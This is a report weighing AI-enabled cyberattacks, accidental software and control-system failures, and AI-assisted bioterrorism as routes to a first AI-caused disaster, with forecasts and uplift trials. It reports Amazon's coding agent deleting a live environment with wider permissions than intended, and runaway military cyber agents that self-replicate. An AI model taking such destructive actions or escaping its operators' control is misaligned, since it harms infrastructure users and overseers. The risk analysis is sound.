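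Under uplift, the median estimate of the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The separate risk model, which counts only the first major worm, gave an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. These damage figures are averages over many possible years, most with no catastrophe. All the figures are rough guides to the order of magnitude, because there were so few respondents and some of them had also commented on drafts of the report.

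The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos. At that time, the median expert expected the uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think their bar has been met, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it. By Epoch AI's estimate, such a model could already be available.

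The worm report is weaker evidence for a blackout. It covers only economic losses and excludes attacks that cause physical damage, which need a much broader range of skills. If a cyberattack comes first, it seems more likely to resemble NotPetya, with thousands of organisations losing their data at once, than the usual scenario of a city without power. Hospitals, ports and banks could be among the victims even if nobody targeted them.

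### Forecasts for the coming year

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, expects a power failure soon. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian* in November 2026, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). He meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems, not a nuclear accident. In his scenario, the attack causes a massive brownout that society could recover from, but that would shock world leaders into paying attention. This would make it a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that leads people to take larger AI dangers more seriously.

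Reports of the interview differ on the details. In Landymore's version, the brownout brings down the financial system or the grid for a long time, while EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) treats a week without the financial system as a separate scenario. Neither gives a probability or a minimum size. The attacker could be a person or an AI system acting alone, so Hinton's forecast doesn't favour misuse over misalignment. Power engineering makes a long blackout hard to cause, and Hinton knows far less about it than about neural networks.

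Attar and Habib of Bridgewater wrote on 13 November that the firm is managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". If that chance stayed the same each year for four years, the probability of at least one such attack would be about 80%. LEAP's median expert implied a far lower chance, 16%, of a disaster from any AI cause by 2031, but an attack could destabilize an economy without reaching LEAP's threshold.

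Bridgewater is an investor, so unlike most forecasters, it loses money if it is badly wrong. But a fund may reasonably prepare for a danger as if it were more likely than the fund believes, and it can profit when other investors later act on the same fear. Greg Jensen, its co-chief investment officer, was also an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026). The paper also doesn't state a threshold for "economically destabilizing". It opens with outages at Microsoft and a wave of fraudulent phone calls to financial firms the day before, and it advises investors to watch such episodes even when they can't tell whether an attacker was involved. This is sensible for investors who have to trade early, but it would be a poor way to count AI-caused disasters.

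Most of the seven former officials and security specialists whom Axios interviewed in February gave no date. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected "the big one" to hit a few targets or a single industry, because nobody would use their best tools on everything at once. If he is right, the damage would more likely be in the billions of dollars than in the hundreds of billions. But that depends on the attacker planning carefully, and worms have often spread further than their makers intended.

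### Why it may not come first

Sceptics can point out that people have feared a cyber catastrophe for decades and that the losses have been modest. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer collected cases that harmed a significant number of companies and for which a public source claimed more than $800 million in damage. He found only 21, including 17 worms from 1998 to 2023. Even these data may overstate the harm, because they include unverifiable figures of $65 billion for the worm SoBig and $67 billion for the worm MyDoom, which Johansmeyer doubts, as do Halstead and Righetti. Without those two, NotPetya is perhaps the costliest worm on record, at about a tenth of LEAP's $100 billion threshold.

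One reply is that the world was lucky in 2017. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch", which stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, with modest changes to the code, either could have cost around $100 billion. This is a worst-case estimate that no real attack has tested. Still, NotPetya reached a tenth of the threshold even though its makers tried to limit it, which makes an attack ten times larger more plausible.

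A harder objection to answer is that cyberattacks have killed few people, and the deaths that researchers attribute to them are spread out. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That total is close to LEAP's 50, but it comes from many attacks over several years. A single attack could kill that many people if it disabled dozens of hospitals at once. So could a long power cut in extreme cold or heat, though that is difficult to achieve for the reasons above. If the threshold counted only deaths, a cyberattack would lose much of its lead over a failed control system or a military strike.

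The most capable attackers also have the most to lose. Chinese state-linked hackers have broken into American infrastructure, but Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that the United States would respond to an attack "not necessarily only in cyberspace". States can usually gain more by using their access to spy, which other governments tolerate to some extent. Fear of prosecution also kept the makers of Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, from using it for a major attack.

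Restraint protects against deliberate attacks much more than against mistakes. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state that already has access to food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage. The people Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, find that AI tools can already handle the first six of the seven stages in a standard description of a cyberattack with little or no human help. When they wrote, there was no reliable component to coordinate these tools and decide what to do in the final stage. They expect states to build one and to aim the resulting weapons at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these is a way to coerce an enemy. A small state might also want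 an agent that retaliates automatically if its government is destroyed. These incentives could lead states to field agents before testing them fully. A runaway program can copy itself and keep operating without the fuel and ammunition that a runaway drone would eventually need.

Claude's part in the 2025 spying campaign makes the missing component seem closer. But there was no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind, and a government cautious enough to hold back its human hackers has good reason not to release an untested agent. Copies of an agent that relies on a large AI model would also need powerful chips to run on, and defenders could look for them there. Even so, a cyberattack could happen this way without anybody ordering it.

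### Whether repairs can keep up

Defenders have the same models as attackers, often earlier, and can use them to find flaws first. Some specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected AI to help defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up. Two defensive programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, have since found flaws at a record rate, according to Attar and Habib.

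Mythos detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities, an average of 23 per project, which maintainers still have to check and fix. At one a week, this would take a project's maintainers a little over five months, just inside Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months. By this rough estimate, writing the fixes in time looks feasible for a typical project, but projects with hundreds of flaws or a single unpaid maintainer would have little margin. Several of GovAI's survey respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough.

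Everyone who uses the software must then install the repair, and attackers have gained an advantage at this stage. A published fix to open-source code reveals where the flaw was, and AI helps attackers exploit it before others have updated. Attar and Habib report that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. They also report that exploits of undisclosed flaws have roughly doubled since the first open-source models with real hacking ability appeared. Better detection could account for some of that doubling, but the shorter interval is harder to explain away.

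For ordinary computers, 11 days can be long enough to install an update. Halstead and Righetti recount that when Microsoft changed the default update settings for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%, and worms became harder to spread. A water company can't update so easily. It may have to stop a pump to change the software that controls it, the manufacturer may no longer supply fixes, and a hurried fix can itself cause an outage. Hospitals have similar trouble with medical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists found that even where the technology is ready, regulated organisations are slow to adopt defensive AI because of compliance rules, the cost of integration and the number of alerts their staff already face.

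Defenders therefore seem likely to keep up with attackers on phones, browsers and large cloud services, but to fall behind for at least some years in small utilities, hospitals and factories. These organisations can reduce the harm without repairing every flaw by separating their networks, keeping offline copies of their data and practising manual operation, much as Dubber and Lazar recommend for critical infrastructure. But someone has to pay for these measures before an attack has shown that they are needed.

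## The case for an accidental failure of software or control systems

People who expect the first disaster to be an accident point out that companies change their software every day, and that any change can introduce a mistake. A hurried repair can shut down a hospital's computers as completely as an attack can, but an attack needs someone with the skill, access and will to carry it out. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute named AI-introduced errors in infrastructure as one of the two most common routes to disaster in their answers.

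### How a mistake becomes a disaster

Faulty AI-written code can spread fastest because a supplier can send an update to all its customers within hours. For example, an AI tool might write a change to a widely used program, and an engineer with dozens of changes to approve might only skim it. The automated tests pass because nobody wrote one for the rare condition in which the new code fails. When that condition arises after the update, many copies fail at about the same time, perhaps including those on the computers that staff need for the repair.

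An AI controller can fail even when its code hasn't changed. Suppose a grid operator uses one to decide how much spare generating capacity to keep ready, and trains it on 15 mild winters. In a record cold spell, demand rises beyond anything in the training data just as gas plants begin to freeze. The controller still produces a figure with high confidence, but the figure is too low. When a large plant stops, the operator has to cut off power to customers in freezing weather. Older controllers also face conditions their designers didn't foresee, but engineers can usually read their rules and work out where they will fail, which is much harder with a large neural network.

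Human operators are supposed to catch such errors, but people stop checking a system that is usually right. If a control-room system makes 50 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, an operator will see a dangerous one about every 200 days. Checking each one for five minutes would take more than four hours a day, nearly all of it spent confirming good advice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill, yet have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

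### Why backups fail together

Engineers protect against breakdowns by installing spares, which works best if the spares fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one shared cause stops several components at once. If two pumps each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given week, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both that week is one in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a bug in shared control software that stops both at once, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. Adding a third pump with the same software would barely reduce the risk of losing them all.

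AI could make shared causes of failure more common. Many utilities might buy controllers built on the same few models, or software containing the same AI-written library (ready-made code that many programs use). Buying from competing suppliers might not help if their programmers ask similar models for the same function and get the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Answering test questions is different from writing control software, but the result gives reason to doubt that two models provide independent checks.

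Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 was a common-mode failure, though nobody has shown that AI caused it. In July the company had introduced a defect when it updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. The update passed its load tests, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the tests focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. On the day of the outage, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting software had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) concluded in its final incident report that the servers would have coped with these conditions without the defect.

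Whenever a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a working server with the same defect. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's usual methods of undoing a change couldn't quickly remove one that was several months old.

### How large such failures have been

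Three earlier software failures give a sense of scale, though none involved modern AI.

On 14 August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy stopped working without warning. For more than an hour, the company's operators didn't realise they were missing alarms, while power lines sagged into trees and shut down. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force estimated the American losses, and *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated the extra deaths in New York City.

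The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the loss in the table, which covers the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies) excluding Microsoft.

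| Event | Deaths | Estimated loss | At least 50 deaths? | At least $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the United States | Yes, by a statistical estimate | No |
| Lion Air crash, 2018 | 189 | About $20 billion to Boeing, for both crashes | Yes | No |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, 2019 | 157 | Included above | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | None confirmed | $5.4 billion to Fortune 500 companies | No | No |

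All of these would pass the $1 billion or 100-death threshold in Manifold's question if an AI system had caused them. None comes near $100 billion, so a software accident would almost certainly have to pass the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold through deaths. Deaths are more likely when the software controls aircraft, home heating or water treatment than when it handles email or payments.

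The blackout also shows how long it could take to recognize such a disaster. Anderson and Bell compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected at that time of year, and published their estimate more than eight years later. An AI-caused blackout could kill more than 50 people and not be recognized as the first disaster until long afterwards.

Future losses could exceed past ones. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation* of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Still, an outage would have to cost more than 18 times the CrowdStrike estimate to reach $100 billion.

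### What AI-written code has broken so far

The outages with the clearest link to AI coding tools have been small. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and it deleted and rebuilt the system's environment. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that this interrupted a cost-tracking service in one part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had given the agent wider permissions than intended. Ordinary access limits would have prevented the deletion, but the agent still made the change.

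Amazon's shopping site also suffered outages in early 2026. An internal note reported by the *Financial Times* listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

The amount of code that AI writes is a stronger reason for concern than these outages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read that much code. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about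 three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

Projects this large have to rely on automated tests for most of their checking. Translations are easier to test because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. But tests can miss unusual conditions, as Microsoft's did in July. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) describes the related concern that engineers may no longer fully understand the systems they build. This would matter most in an emergency, when they have to find a fault quickly in code that nobody on the team wrote.

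Measured defect rates give these worries some support. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found that 45% of their code samples contained a known type of security flaw. The same year, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. Both companies profit from concern about bad code, and models have improved greatly since then. But better models might not reduce the total number of defects. If AI-written code had half as many defects per line but companies produced ten times as much of it, they would have five times as many defects.

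### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was the first of several incidents that week. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country, and on 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in an interview that he suspected AI, based on what an industry contact he wouldn't name had told him. He also called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98% certain that they weren't a cyberattack.

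The FAA's failure has an explanation that doesn't involve AI. A flood of data destabilised old air traffic equipment and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of 22 regional control centres. According to *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026), the contractor L3Harris traced the flood to two incompatible types of router, and a change from copper to fibre-optic cable made the problem worse. The week before, the head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise had said that the company's equipment involved in the failure worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on. The two companies disagree about whose mistake it was, but neither blames AI.

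Microsoft also said that AI agents had no part in its outage. This doesn't rule out that an AI tool helped write the July update, but there is no evidence that one did.

AI probably contributed indirectly to the bank failures. Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*), and an FBI official traced the problem to software released the same day. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that badly applied fixes for security flaws were linked to the banking outages and to a failure at the National Security Agency (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had been finding such flaws faster than staff could safely repair them. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains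 what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed security fixes had caused the outages. The report relies on three anonymous people, and executives might prefer to blame the large number of flaws found by AI rather than their own testing. But Chase's account, that a software release contained a bug, is compatible with theirs because that release could have been a rushed security fix.

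In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that most of the malfunctions appeared to result from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. This explanation fits the malfunctions at the banks and the NSA much better than it fits the two largest disruptions. Their earlier column, *Trust, but prepare* (2026), attributed the FAA's failure to the replacement of old wiring.

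Tim Allen (2026) blames AI more directly in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*. He argues that executives have replaced experienced developers with AI-written code and that systems are breaking as a result. This may be true at some companies, but it doesn't explain a router incompatibility. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb says that cascading failures have happened for decades and that these outages had nothing to do with AI-written code. There is also no clear evidence that outages have become more frequent. The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

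If a botched fix for a flaw found by AI killed 50 people, forecasters would have to decide whether the disaster counted. It might not have happened without AI, which would meet this report's definition of an AI-caused disaster. But a person would have made the error, so the error wouldn't clearly be "AI-introduced". The accident would have a structural cause, because people were under pressure to repair systems before attackers could exploit them.

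### AI in control rooms

Governments have already warned about AI in operational technology. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and other allied agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise companies to use AI only where its benefits justify the added risk, to test it thoroughly, and to keep people responsible for safety. They also recommend sending plant data to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back to the controls.

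The agencies warn about two of the mechanisms above. A model can become less accurate as a plant and its surroundings change, and staff can lose the skill to run the plant without it. They also say large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in such plants. Their guidance isn't legally binding, and it includes no estimate of how often these failures happen.

In February 2026, the technology consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It suggested that the cause could be as ordinary as a well-meaning engineer's faulty update or a misplaced decimal point. Gartner gave no probability and set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a power cut of a few hours might fulfil the prediction without coming close to a disaster. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the warning, since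 its clients include companies that might buy its advice on avoiding a disaster.

### How much slow adoption and safety systems help

Safety-critical industries adopt new technology slowly. Regulators examine aircraft software for years before approving it, and power companies keep control equipment for decades. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI controller will cause a disaster in the next year or two.

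Safety regulation offers less protection against failures in the ordinary software that surrounds safety-critical equipment. Chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after a Microsoft outage blocked warnings about the gas (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*). The hotel depended on an office service for a safety alarm. A regulator who checks only a plant's control system could easily miss such a dependence.

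Safety systems that don't share sensors or software with the AI controller, such as relief valves, provide stronger protection. But a system that protects equipment can still fail to protect people. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected overloaded lines and generators as designed. That prevented serious damage and made it easier to restore power, but it also shifted the load onto other lines and helped the blackout spread.

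An AI error is more likely to pass the 50-death threshold in services that are dangerous to shut down. The FAA was able to ground flights as a precaution (FAA, *Nationwide Ground Stop*), which delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*). A hospital can't suspend intensive care in the same way, and a city can't go without heating for long in a freezing winter.

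### Whether AI will prevent more failures than it causes

AI also finds bugs, and over several years it could make software much more reliable. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the number of fixes should peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

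Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 repaired about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. If the same share of fixes broke something, there would be about eight times as many breakages, and testing would have to become about eight times as effective to keep the number level. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. More staff can apply fixes faster, but the person who approves a fix may still not know which other systems it affects.

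AI could help with that too, by testing how a change interacts with the rest of a company's software and by speeding up recovery. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages while trying to understand their outage. The company now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by giving engineers more AI agents to diagnose faults. The November outage also disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so those agents would have to run separately from the services they are meant to restore.

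If Steinhauer is right about the peak, the danger from rushed fixes should be greatest in the next year or two. The danger from AI controllers will probably grow later, as utilities install them and staff get used to trusting them. An accidental disaster in 2027 would therefore be more likely to start with a bad update, and one in the 2030s with an AI controller.

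## The case for a biological attack

Few software failures or cyberattacks would be severe enough to kill 50 people. An epidemic can pass that number in its first weeks and go on to kill millions, as COVID-19 did. People who expect the first mass deaths from AI to come from a biological attack argue that AI models are making the skills needed for one available to many more people, and that only one of those people has to succeed.

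People who expect a biological attack to come first also argue that no smaller attack may precede it. Faulty software updates and computer break-ins cause minor outages all the time, so companies and governments can learn from them. But a contagious pathogen might either die out before anybody notices it or spread across the world, with little in between.

### From an intention to an outbreak

For a biological attack to happen, someone has to want an epidemic, plan the attack, acquire equipment and materials, produce the pathogen and release it. Failure at any stage prevents the attack. If a person who already has the intention had a 50% chance of success at each of the other four stages, the chance of completing them all would be about 6%. If AI raised the chance at two of those stages to 90%, the total would more than triple to about 20%, but most attempts would still fail.

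AI seems likely to help most with planning and production. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) considers AI systems that coach a novice through laboratory work, help design the operation, or help identify a new pathogen. The last would be more dangerous but harder to achieve. AI helps less with the physical parts of acquisition and release, and a chatbot that answers questions doesn't give its user a motive to kill.

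### How 1% a year becomes 12,000 deaths

Righetti estimated the risk from "lone wolves", individuals or groups of up to five who don't take orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The estimate starts with the number of people who could afford the equipment. The table gives Righetti's rough figures for the share of these people who could make a known virus in a laboratory, first without further AI progress and then with the AI help that the report assumes.

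| Group | People who could afford it | Able to make a virus | Able with the assumed AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Righetti estimates that there would be about 89,000 capable people without the AI and 981,000 with it, after excluding those who would fail outside a professional laboratory or get caught. Hardly any of them would try; among the science graduates, Righetti assumes that three in every 100 million would make a serious attempt in a given year without AI, and six with it. About one in five released pathogens would cause an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

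The product of these factors, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, largely because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

The last step is to multiply by the number of deaths per epidemic, for which Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million. This gives 3,750 expected deaths a year without the AI and 25,000 with it, a difference of about 21,000. Righetti's own totals are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000, which produce the headline figure of 12,000 additional deaths a year. The results probably differ because Righetti ran simulations in which every input varied and took the middle result, which needn't equal the product of the central inputs.

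The expected 12,000 deaths a year is an average. No lone attacker would cause an epidemic in about 99 years out of 100, but more than a million people might die in the remaining year.

The inputs are very uncertain, so Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability with AI help is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. The low end equals the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower figures, with a median of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

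Righetti's scenario also assumes that AI can help with an attack. It requires a controlled trial in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and a panel of judges that rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

But the estimate omits attacks by states and larger groups, and attacks with pathogens that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. An anthrax attack that killed 60 people would pass LEAP's threshold but fall outside the estimate. Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on total biological risk.

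### Why a fivefold rise still leaves an epidemic unlikely

The second estimate comes from a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

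That test's makers worked with 57 virologists to write its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most of the surveyed experts thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

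The fivefold rise starts from a very small number. At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years on average, and at 1.5%, about once every 67 years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would rise from about 3% to 14%. That is a large risk for an event that would kill at least 100,000 people, and a government could reasonably spend heavily to reduce it. But a 1.5% chance in any given year is a weak reason to predict an epidemic in 2027.

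This also doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. Experts who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have pictured models that were much better at everything else too. o3's early success was evidence of rapid progress, but it also suggested that the test requires less general ability than they had assumed. Multiple-choice tests are becoming less informative for another reason. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test tasks no longer distinguish between models, although recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real attacks.

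A later survey by the institute supports this more cautious reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again a 0.3% chance, in this case of an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, but they evidently didn't think the test result had already multiplied the risk by five. Their figure also covers accidental lab leaks, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower.

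### What novices managed in a laboratory

Early experiments on uplift, the improvement AI gives over other available help, tested only planning. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a model, and all the plans had serious flaws. The models were weak by current standards and sometimes refused to answer, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

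*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They were randomly assigned to have either internet access alone or access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The three core tasks stood in for the stages of producing a virus, but nobody made anything dangerous, and the virus used in the last task doesn't cause disease.

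Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But AI seemed to help with parts of the work. On one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

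The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Still, Righetti's scenario requires AI to add ten percentage points to graduates' success rate on a complete procedure, and the models of mid-2025 added nothing measurable on a simplified version. Righetti helped produce both the risk model and, as a senior author of the trial, the best evidence that one of the risk model's conditions hadn't been met.

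The result surprised most of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

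They also said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double their estimate of the risk, presumably because the other stages would remain as hard.

### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism have long argued that written advice can't replace practice. A biologist knows how healthy cells look and how to keep a sample clean, partly from years of watching others and making mistakes. This tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading a description of it.

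A reanalysis in November 2026 suggests that bad advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined participants' notebooks and AI conversations from a task that required some choices at a computer before the laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. The manual work may therefore have been much less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

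The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case the others wouldn't have done as well even with perfect advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, so its results may already understate what a novice could do with a current model.

Some of SecureBio's scientists go further and call the barrier a myth. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which they think a novice can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only routine techniques. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

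Learning one technique is much easier than carrying out a whole project, though. About 94% of all participants didn't complete the three core tasks, even though they had a working laboratory and free materials and didn't have to hide. A determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, but Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people who would spend a month on such a project would keep going for a year.

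No repeat of the trial with 2026 models has settled the question. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected the AI group's success rate to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Experts and forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on virology tests and overestimated how much it would help people in the lab, so their record gives some support to both sides.

### What developers' own tests find

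Before releasing a model, AI companies now test whether it could help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Specialists in biology and defence also tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None of the experts gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few world-leading specialists could provide.

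On this evidence, Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company says it can't be fully confident about this and is being cautious. It judges that the model can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. It had reached the same judgement about the earlier Mythos 5, though less clearly than for the models before it. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

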